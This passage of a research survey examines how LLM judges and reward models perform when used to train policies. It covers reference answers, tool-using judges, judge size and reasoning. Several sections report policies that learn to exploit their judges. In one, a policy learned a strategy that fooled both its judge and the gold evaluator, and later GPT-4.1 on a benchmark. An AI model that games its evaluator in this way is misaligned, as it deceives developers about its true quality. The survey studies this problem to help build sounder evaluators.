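Adding the reference removed about three-quarters of the improvement from the article, probably because two good summaries of the same article include different facts. A judge that relies on the reference finds no support for a true sentence that the reference leaves out, even though the article supports it. Comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, which may be why the judge relied on the reference when it had both.

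On questions with a single correct answer, a reference helped even on its own, and adding one to the background knowledge raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points, from 0.852. Giving the judge the figure of $187,500 in the software licence example should therefore be safe. A model explanation is riskier, because the judge might mark down good explanations that take a different approach.

### Acting on an uninformed judge's feedback

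A judge that flags most correct sentences does little harm unless someone acts on its reports. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a model does. They collected 1,080 responses from two small open models to instructions with 1,664 checkable requirements in total, such as writing only in capital letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed what was wrong with each response, the original model revised it, and a program counted the requirements met. They ran similar tests on factual questions and arithmetic problems.

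| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source or instruction | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Feedback from the uninformed judge led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331, while a bare instruction to revise led them to fix 98 and break 56. So the judge's reports didn't help the models find real failures, and they led the models to undo correct work. For example, a judge that doesn't know a letter was supposed to be written entirely in capitals might object to the capitals. Over repeated rounds, the share of requirements met in a subset of 300 responses fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then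 68%.

A more realistic version of the test hid only part of the instruction from the judge, instead of all of it. The judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format and wording, as if those were in a separate system prompt. One round of its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points.

A judge that has the source can still give unhelpful feedback. On arithmetic, Gemini was given the full problem, but only about 20% of its complaints were correct, and the solutions got slightly worse. With the same information, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the results on all three tasks by 6 to 16 points. None of these tests changed the models' parameters, so they are not training experiments. But a policy in training would face a similar problem if an uninformed judge gave low scores to responses that met every requirement.

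The researchers wrote down their predictions, with numerical thresholds, before most of the experiments. They kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their threshold, although 50 went in the predicted direction. The broad contrasts between judges with and without the source mostly held, but the attempts to use information theory to predict which individual answers would benefit most from the source failed. The theory is therefore a reasonable guide to what a judge needs to see, but not to how much difference seeing it will make in a given case.

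### A larger judge that declined to decide

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that a larger judge did worse than a smaller one with the same evidence. They gave judges 300 real-world claims, each with a packet containing fact-checkers' evidence and some passages about other claims. The judges couldn't search for more evidence, and had to label each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

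A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 186 claims, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 156, and a 31-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family on 157.

The larger Qwen model seemed to interpret the evidence at least as well as the smaller one. When it judged a claim supported or refuted, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the smaller model. But it answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model. 210 of the claims were clearly supported or refuted, so that answer was usually wrong.

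In one case, the claim named two men who had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the incident and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9-billion-parameter judge treated this as a minor gap and answered "supported", which was the fact-checkers' verdict. The 27-billion-parameter judge answered "not enough information" because nothing linked those names to the event. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed the prompt more closely.

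The prompt may account for much of the result. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed it in earlier work with the 9-billion-parameter model, and they didn't try one tuned for the larger model. They also ran compressed versions of all the models, with reasoning switched off. The study shows that a developer can't assume a larger judge will make better use of the same evidence, but these limits mean it doesn't show that small judges are generally better.

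The larger judge's caution helped when the evidence was missing. Given only passages about other claims, it still reached a verdict on 21 claims, while the smaller judge did so on 43. In training, how much this caution hurts depends on the scoring. If only "supported" earns a reward, the larger judge would reward 42% of the supported claims and the smaller one 69%. Running the smaller judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its total from 186 to 196.

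### Judges that run code

A fixed packet of documents can't contain everything a judge might need. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent whose work changes files or a database. The agent's log may look complete even when the database doesn't match it. A judge with tools can query the database, reopen the files or run the program before it gives a verdict. Running code and searching were the most common uses of tools among the 34 tool-using judges that the survey examined in detail.

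A tool can sometimes more than make up for a weaker model. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 310 difficult programming problems. For each problem, the judge chose between a correct solution from the dataset and a failing one written by GPT-4. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose correctly 31% of the time without tools and 71% with a code interpreter. The much stronger GPT-4o, with a detailed prompt but no tools, was correct 38% of the time.

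All the judges without tools did worse than guessing, probably because they preferred the style of GPT-4's programs. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much a tool would help a judge without this bias. Besides running code, the interpreter, an OpenAI service, could write its own tests and draw a conclusion, which the judge then read, so some of the judge's apparent skill may have come from the service.

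Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small judges to use such a tool themselves. Their TIR-Judge writes a short Python program, runs it, reads the result and can then run another, up to three times. They trained it on about 26,000 sets of answers with known preferences. A correct verdict received full reward only if the code also ran without errors and the output had the right format.

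In one example, the task was to write a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge counted 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, found that the second contained lower-case letters, and chose the first. The 8-billion-parameter model it was built from counted by reading and got 23 and 20. It then preferred the second response on the mistaken grounds that 20 was more than 23.

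On RewardBench 2, where a judge has to pick the one good answer from a set, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge averaged 73.4% and Claude Opus 4, presumably a far larger model, averaged 76.5%. But TIR-Judge was ahead in mathematics, with 84.1% against 74.9%, and far behind on factual accuracy, with 64.8% against 82.7%. Its Python interpreter can check a calculation but not a fact such as who won an election.

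The interpreter was of little use to the untrained model. On five sets of questions with checkable answers, it raised accuracy from 65.5% to 65.7% when the model compared two answers, and lowered it from 61.1% to 56.7% when the model scored answers one at a time. After training, TIR-Judge reached 75.7% in comparisons, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned only in text (75.3%), but the larger judge was 7 points better on a separate test of judging code. To separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, Xu, Chen and colleagues trained judges on the same data with the interpreter switched off. These did worse on reasoning and on following instructions, but slightly better on chat and safety.

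Tools don't always close the gap between small and large models. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) tested how well agents, rather than judges, could find the part of a program relevant to a task. Tools that described the program's structure raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 11.4% to 21.4%, but a 32-billion-parameter model reached 28.9% without them. When the tools returned random output, two of the small models did worse than with no extra tools. Irrelevant tool output could mislead a small judge in the same way.

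### Judges that search the web

A search engine is the natural tool for judging factual answers. *OpenReward* (2025) argues that judges of long reports need one because errors may be subtle and spread over many claims, and a judge that relies on memory tends to reward fluency and structure rather than accuracy. Findeis and colleagues built a judge that splits an answer into separate facts, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and checks it against search results. They tested the judge on pairs of long answers, after adding errors to one answer in each pair.

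With a simple prompt, GPT-4o found the better answer 63% of the time without the search and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt that also asked it to write its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without the search and 80% with it. Non-expert human annotators were right about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. For a model that already knows most of the facts, careful prompting can achieve much of what a search does. The search would probably matter more for recent or obscure facts, but the experiment didn't test these separately.

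The results for tools in mathematics were mixed. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o got wrong, the judges with a code interpreter were right only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tool outperformed them all. On easy programming problems, where strong judges were already right more than 97% of the time, running code lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. You et al. also found uneven gains when they compared five judges with tools or several cooperating models on three common benchmarks.

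### What a tool leaves to the judge

If the judge can turn the whole requirement into a computation, such as counting letters, a tool can determine whether the answer meets it. A proof checker is the extreme case, provided that the formal statement is right. In these cases, the judge needs only enough skill to run the check and read the result. In most others, it still has to decide what to check.

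In the software licence example, a calculator would confirm the arithmetic behind both the policy's wrong answer, $30,000 ($240,000 ÷ 24 × 3), and the correct one, $187,500. To choose between them, the judge has to know that the licence and the support need separate treatment, or at least suspect it and search for the accounting rule. Findeis and colleagues found similar failures when they read 30 of their judge's mistakes. In 9 cases it had picked the wrong tool, for example checking facts when the better response was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, it was wrong both with and without the tools.

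Sometimes the policy has already run the necessary test, and the judge only has to notice. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that only reads the logs of agents working at a computer. It gave the successful attempt a higher score than the failed one in about 78% of pairs. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its result. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's, while the other agent never made this comparison on the real database. The judge could see this difference in the logs. If neither agent had run the comparison, the judge would have had to guess which new query was correct, whereas a judge with access to the database could have run the comparison itself.

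Even then, the choice of tests matters. Suppose a program gives the wrong result on 2% of possible inputs. A judge that tries 20 random inputs will miss the fault 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), but one that tries 200 will miss it less than 2% of the time, so more computation solves this problem. But if the program fails only for 29 February 2000, random dates will almost never reveal the fault, while a judge that checks leap-year dates can find it in a few tests. If a judge always runs the same kinds of test, programs with faults that those tests miss keep earning full marks during training, so the policy isn't trained to avoid those faults.

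## Training experiments: larger evaluators and longer thinking

An evaluator that does well on a fixed set of answers, with or without tools, may still fail once a policy starts learning from its verdicts. Researchers test for this by training policies on the evaluator's verdicts and tracking the policies' true quality with a gold evaluator or an answer key. Most of these experiments have varied the evaluator's size, its training, or how long it thinks before giving a verdict.

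### Larger reward models hold up for longer

Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2022. In the experiments with a gold reward model described earlier, smaller reward models trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. Whatever the size of the reward model, the gold score followed roughly the same formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and the policy's starting score is set to zero. α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon improvement turns into decline. α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, but β fell smoothly as the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

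The formula puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and by a divergence of 55 the policy is no better than when it started. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 at a divergence of 20. So a modest improvement in the evaluator can allow much more useful training, but the score still eventually declines unless β is zero.

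More training data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whether their accuracy comes from size or data. If that were generally true, a developer could choose an evaluator by its test accuracy alone.

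When the same reward model trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point, and the gap between reward and gold score was nearly the same too. This was the most surprising result, because a larger policy might be expected to find an evaluator's mistakes sooner. The larger policy gained less, but it had started from a higher score. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warned that their results might not extend to policies capable of deliberately manipulating an evaluator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later reported a similar result, with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploiting the same weak evaluator at a comparable rate.

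### The judge's ability and its lead over the policy

A larger reward model might stay useful for longer during training because it is better in absolute terms, or because it is further ahead of the policy. If only its lead over the policy matters, a developer needs a better evaluator for every better policy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by training small policies on school mathematics with 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and did not change during training. They saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and had to say immediately whether the final answer was correct. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution that correctly listed the numbers of pictures three people had drawn as 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

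The table shows results for the smaller policy, which had 0.5 billion parameters and solved 33% of the test problems before this training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
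| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did slightly worse than a Qwen judge less than half its size, so parameter count is a poor way to compare judges from different families.

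Wang compared two judge-policy pairs, chosen in advance, to test whether a judge's lead over the policy determines how long the judge lasts. A 3-billion-parameter judge trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, about one-sixth its size, and a 7-billion-parameter judge trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, about one-fifth its size. The smaller judge also had the larger lead in skill, so if the hypothesis were right, it should have lasted at least as long as the larger one. But after about 17 steps it was accepting 30% of the wrong answers it had originally rejected, a level the larger judge took about 45 steps to reach.

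This suggests that the judge's absolute ability matters more than its lead over the policy. But the data from all 12 combinations could not formally separate the two explanations, and each combination had only two to four runs. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the policy.

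None of the judges clearly improved its policy. The largest average gain at any point was about 4 percentage points, which is within the noise on 200 test problems. When an answer key supplied the reward instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, so at least for that policy, the judges were the reason training didn't clearly help. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy didn't reliably improve even with the answer key.

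### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev and colleagues ran the broadest study of evaluator size, using short stories. In each round, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt and the judge compared them in both orders. If the verdicts cancelled out, the training program dropped the pair. Otherwise, it updated the policy with online direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other.

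Raychev and colleagues measured progress with Elo ratings. A difference in rating corresponds to a probability of winning:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings have even odds of winning. A player rated 100 points higher wins 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins 91%. Here the players were versions of the policies saved during training, and the gold evaluator decided which of two stories won. Only differences between ratings within one set of matches are meaningful, so a rating of 1,500 from the gold evaluator can't be compared with 1,500 from the judge used in training.

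The table gives the best rating a policy reached in six of the combinations. "Immediate" judges gave only a verdict, while "thinking" judges reasoned first.

| Judge | Policy | Peak gold rating | Step of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, immediate | 4 billion | 1,488 | 420 |
| 8 billion, immediate | 4 billion | 1,549 | 460 |
| 14 billion, immediate | 4 billion | 1,719 | 430 |
| 8 billion, thinking | 4 billion | 1,507 | 460 |
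| 14 billion, thinking | 4 billion | 1,451 | 440 |
| 4 billion, immediate | 8 billion | 1,736 | 450 |

Among immediate judges, the gains continued well past the size of the policy. The 14-billion-parameter judge raised the peak by 231 points over the 4-billion-parameter one, so the gold evaluator would prefer the better-trained policy's story about 79% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with this judge did almost as well as a policy twice its size trained with the smallest judge in the table. Thinking judges also improved with size, but less regularly, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

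Doubling an immediate judge's size adds 136 points and doubling the policy's size adds 176, according to a formula fitted to all 16 combinations of size and judge type. These averages come from one set of runs and may not hold for larger models. The recorded runs lasted only about 460 steps, and the policies in the table peaked near the end, so nobody knows how much longer their judges would have remained adequate.

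Policy size had a different effect under thinking judges. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, but it did so near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Larger policies seem to have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner, which would contradict Gao and colleagues' result. They measured distance from the starting point rather than steps, but this doesn't explain the difference, because their larger policy moved less far in the same number of steps. Under an immediate judge of the same size, however, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until step 450, so a large policy doesn't always peak early under a smaller judge. With only one run for each combination, some of the difference may be chance.

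Training the judge raised the policy's peak rating, but with thinking judges the advantage didn't clearly last. In a separate set of matches, the policy with a trained 4-billion-parameter thinking judge peaked at 803, while the policy with an untrained judge of the same size peaked at 542. By step 460, the first policy had fallen to 501 even though its reward kept rising, and the second had just reached its peak. Ten steps earlier the first had led by 577 to 414, so the order at the end may mean little. Among immediate judges, the policy with the trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

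All these ratings come from the gold evaluator trained on Reddit votes, which may be a poor judge of the policies' own stories. At the peak of one highly rated run, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. No people rated the stories, but Raychev and colleagues used a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare policies trained by immediate judges with policies trained by thinking judges. It rated the immediate judges' policies higher in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold evaluator's ranking.

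### Why a more accurate evaluator can train a worse policy

Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with a thinking judge saved at different stages of its training. After 250 steps, the judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 79.2% of a fixed set of story pairs, and after 300 steps on 82.3%. Yet the less accurate 250-step version produced the better policy, as scored by the same gold evaluator.

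Raychev and colleagues suggest that it matters where a judge errs as well as how often. Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones, so a judge that errs at random on 21% of pairs could train a better policy than one that errs on 18%, nearly always by preferring the more sentimental story. They did not measure whether their two judges differed in this way. The result could also be due to chance, because the comparison used single runs.

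An evaluator can also train a policy poorly even when it ranks every output correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas learning also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose three essays have true qualities of 2, 5 and 8. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks every pair correctly but gives the policy only a weak signal to learn from. One that scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 ranks the best two in the wrong order but still pushes the policy strongly away from the worst essay.

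Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(variance of the reward)^(−1/3)

where the variance is taken over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than a very inaccurate one, although that proof treats the policy as a simple table with a separate adjustable number for each output. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a reward model with a wider spread of scores sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did.

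The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy. One that gives every competent essay nearly full marks may work well for a policy that often writes bad essays but provide almost no training signal for a policy that writes only competent ones. A developer may then need a different evaluator as the policy improves, even if the policy never learns to fool the current one.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, and used each in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality, where 1 means exactly the same order and 0 no relationship, was 0.75 when the reward model only had to pick the best of several outputs from an unchanged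 policy, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes trained policies of quite different quality.

For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative when each test pair contained a very good output and a middling one. This makes sense because training moves the policy towards outputs that score well, so the evaluator increasingly has to tell good outputs from very good ones. Accuracy in choosing between two outputs is one minus the selection error, so tests of selection error should also include such pairs.

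How closely an evaluator matches the policy may matter too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models that had a different base model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts. They scored well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several outputs, but did worse than other reward models when used for reinforcement learning. A developer who picks the top reward model from a public ranking may therefore get a worse policy than one who trains a reward model for their own policy.

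### A small judge that reasons and a larger one that does not

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that answered immediately usually trained better policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It scored responses to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and these scores were used to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The judges then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

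Judges that scored immediately all led to severe reward hacking. The policies eventually got nearly full marks from the judge they were trained with, while the gold evaluator's scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed this collapse and raised the peak gold score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. The gold evaluator's scores kept rising when a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before scoring.

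How the reasoning judges were trained was crucial. Most first learned to reproduce the gold evaluator's written reasoning, then had reinforcement learning that rewarded them for scores close to the gold evaluator's. Others had only the reinforcement learning. The table compares their agreement with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Copied the gold evaluator's reasoning? | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies |
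|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, immediate | No | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Yes | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning | Yes | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning | No | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning | No | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

The 4-billion-parameter judge that had copied the reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge that had not were almost equally accurate on fixed responses, but training with them had opposite results. A developer could not have predicted this from their accuracy.

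Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. The judge with the shortest reasoning led to the worst reward hacking, and the one with the longest led to the highest gold scores. The judge with the shortest reasoning also had about a quarter fewer training examples, so length may not explain the whole difference.

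This reasoning took a lot of computing power. A run of 1,200 steps lasted about 120 hours and used four machines of eight graphics processors each for the policy, plus four more such machines for the judge. Because of these demands, the researchers did not try a reasoning judge with more than 8 billion parameters.

However, the high gold scores came from a strategy that misled the gold evaluator as well as the judge, not from better responses. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of one policy's outputs and found that it used this strategy consistently. Warning the gold evaluator about the strategy in its instructions didn't help. The same policy also misled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The small reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator better than the large immediate judge did,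 but because the policy had learned to fool that evaluator, the small judge was no more adequate by the standard of true quality.

### Conflicting results on thinking

The two studies agree more than they first seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges by rewarding correct verdicts. The judges had no gold evaluator reasoning to copy, because the gold evaluator answered immediately. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges that were trained in a similar way also led to reward hacking. Reasoning judges succeeded, as measured by the gold evaluator, only when they had copied its reasoning.

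The type of gold evaluator may explain the rest. In Raychev and colleagues' study, an immediate gold evaluator usually favoured policies trained by immediate judges. In Liu and colleagues' study, a reasoning gold evaluator favoured policies trained by judges that reasoned as it did. A judge that reaches its verdicts in the same way as the gold evaluator may make the same mistakes. A policy that exploits these shared mistakes appears to improve, while one that exploits the judge's other mistakes appears to get worse.

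This is a conjecture, though Raychev and colleagues raise a version of it. They suggest that on unfamiliar stories, the gold evaluator and the immediate judges may both fall back on preferences inherited from their starting models, which all belong to the Qwen3 family. The misleading outputs in the other study fit the idea, but they don't show that copying the reasoning transferred the blind spot. The studies also differ in their tasks, training methods and length of training. Liu and colleagues saw the gold scores rise fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps, long after Raychev and colleagues' recorded runs ended.

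Researchers could test the conjecture by having both kinds of gold evaluator rate the policies from both studies and asking people to rate a sample of the same outputs. If each gold evaluator rated policies trained by judges like itself higher, while the people saw no such difference, the disagreement would mostly reflect how the studies measured quality.

### Thinking time and an answer key

Mathematics avoids this difficulty because answers can be checked against an answer key, and persuasive writing doesn't affect that check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition. The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw no reference answers. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.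 The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

The judge reasoned before giving its verdict, and training against it worked at first. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. Accuracy then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. So training against a judge can take a policy past the judge's own level, but in this case the policy didn't stay there, and without an answer key the developer wouldn't have known when to stop training.

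Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to exploit the weakened judge faster. This is cleaner evidence that inference compute helps than either of the studies with learned gold evaluators, because the judge's parameters and training stayed the same and the measure of quality was reliable. But the restricted judge could hardly work through a competition problem, so the experiment doesn't show how much a judge gains from thinking for even longer.

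The policy's outputs also affected how much the judge reasoned. As the policy trained, the unrestricted judge's visible response shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer who gives a judge plenty of time to think can't assume it will keep using that time.

### Many verdicts from a small judge

Another way to use inference compute is to run the same judge repeatedly and combine its verdicts. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with using a larger model. The judge, a 27-billion-parameter model developed at DeepSeek, wrote its own principles for each question, critiqued the responses against them and scored each response from 1 to 10. The principles could differ between repetitions, and a response's final score was the sum of its scores. With 32 repetitions, the maximum score rises from 10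 to 320, which can separate responses that would often tie in a single repetition.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of responses with known preferences, a single verdict per question was right 86.0% of the time. Combining 32 verdicts raised this to 88.5%, comparable to a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. When a second reward model, built on the same 27-billion-parameter base, discarded the less reliable verdicts before the vote, eight verdicts were enough for the best result in the comparison. Long reasoning was less successful. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length but had no training as a judge, did worse on a sample of 300 questions than a trained model with 236 billion parameters.

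Sampling many verdicts from a small evaluator takes less memory and training than using a larger one, but not necessarily less computation. Thirty-two verdicts from a 27-billion-parameter model would take more computation than one verdict of the same length from a 671-billion-parameter model, even if the larger model used all its parameters for each token (32 × 27 = 864). It uses only some of them, which widens the gap. The gains from more verdicts also shrink quickly. On average across several benchmarks, eight verdicts raised the score from 67.9 to 70.6, and 32 raised it only to 71.0. Scoring the 5.3 million answers in a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take about 170 million verdicts at 32 per answer.

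Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their judge on fixed responses and left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. It may help less in training, because repeated judging reduces random errors, which do relatively little harm there, but strengthens consistent errors, which a policy can learn to exploit. If a judge is right about an answer 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of nine verdicts is right 73% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if it accepts a particular kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, taking the majority raises that to 73%. Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to exploit the judge even though they averaged eight verdicts per answer.

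## Training experiments: reference answers and rubrics

A reference answer or a rubric might correct the consistent mistakes that remain after repeated verdicts. Robotics researchers trained policies with this kind of help years before language-model judges became common.

### A critic that sees more than the robot

A robot that works from camera images has to learn both what is in front of it and what to do. In a simulator, the training program already has the position of every object. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used this information in an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Training moves the actor towards the actions with the highest estimates. In this version, the critic received the simulator's full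 state, while the actor received only camera images.

In the simplest task, moving a dot to a target, the full state was four numbers for position and velocity, while each image contained 30,000 (100 × 100 pixels in three colours). A critic trained on the four numbers learns much faster which actions are good, so it gives the actor useful guidance sooner. Pinto and colleagues report significant improvements on three simulated tasks, including one in which a robot arm picks up a block. The finished policy doesn't need the critic, so it works even where the full state is unknown. After training with randomly varied textures, lighting and camera positions, policies controlled a real arm without any real-world training data.

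A critic can also know more than the policy in one respect and less in another. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) analysed critics that see the current state but not the policy's history, which is everything the policy has observed and done so far. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot has to leave a set of four rooms by the good exit rather than the bad one, and only the colour of a beacon shows which is which.

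Suppose the good exit earns 1 and the bad exit 0. A robot that has seen the beacon always chooses correctly, while one that hasn't is right half the time. If both stand at the same crossing, the state is the same, so the critic has to give them the same value. If half the robots at the crossing have seen the beacon, that value is 0.75, although the true values are 1 and 0.5. A walk from the crossing to the beacon and back also ends in the state where it began, so any credit for the walk there is cancelled on the walk back. The trip earns no net credit, even though it raises the robot's chance of success from 0.5 to 1.

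Baisero and Amato prove that such a critic's estimates are generally biased. The estimates often have no fixed value to converge to, because the mix of histories that lead to a state changes over time. They point out that this could hardly matter in the earlier robot tasks, where each image showed nearly the whole workspace and the robot had nothing to remember. They propose a critic that takes both the history and the state. Training with it produced better policies, or produced them faster, than training with a critic that had only one of the two.

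Christiano's model of oversight leads to a similar warning, because its guarantee holds only if the overseer knows everything the agent knows. An evaluator should normally get privileged information in addition to what the policy saw, not in place of it. A judge that has a reference answer but can't see which files an agent opened is in much the same position as the critic in the four rooms.

### A judge with the answer in English

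Language models reason worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and a language-model judge may have the same weakness. In *Gained In Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a worked answer in English. The 7-billion-parameter policy was first trained on translations of English answers, then answered mathematics questions in 18 languages without seeing the worked answer.

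For each question, the policy wrote eight answers. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, compared all 28 pairs in both orders and chose the answer closer in meaning to the English answer. An answer's reward from the judge was the share of its seven comparisons it won. Automatic checks could add up to three more points, one each for the correct result, the right format and the right language.

To find out what the reference contributed, the researchers swapped the final results of right and wrong solutions and tested the judge on the combinations. The table shows how often the judge chose the better answer.

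| Better answer | Worse answer | Judge without the reference | Judge with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning, right result | Wrong reasoning, wrong result | 76% | 86% |
| Right reasoning, wrong result | Wrong reasoning, wrong result | 47% | 60% |
| Right reasoning, right result | Wrong reasoning, right result | 81% | 77% |

The reference helped most when both results were wrong. This matters early in training, when the policy may get all eight results wrong and every attempt would get the same score against the answer key. But the reference lowered accuracy when both results were right, perhaps because a matching result made the wrong reasoning look closer to the English answer than it was.

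The reference also made the judge more consistent. Judges sometimes prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In such a cycle, each answer wins one of its two comparisons, so all three get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. Cycles became more common as the number of answers grew, but were consistently rarer when the judge had the reference.

The effect on the trained policy was smaller. Averaged over four tests, the policy scored 64.6% when its judge had the reference and 63.5% when it didn't. With the reference, scores rose by 1.1 and 3.2 points on the two mathematics tests and by 1.2 points on reading comprehension, but fell by 1.0 on general knowledge. The 9-point improvement in judging probably made so little difference because both runs also used an answer key to reward correct results, which limited how much the judge's errors could affect the policy when it had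 no reference.

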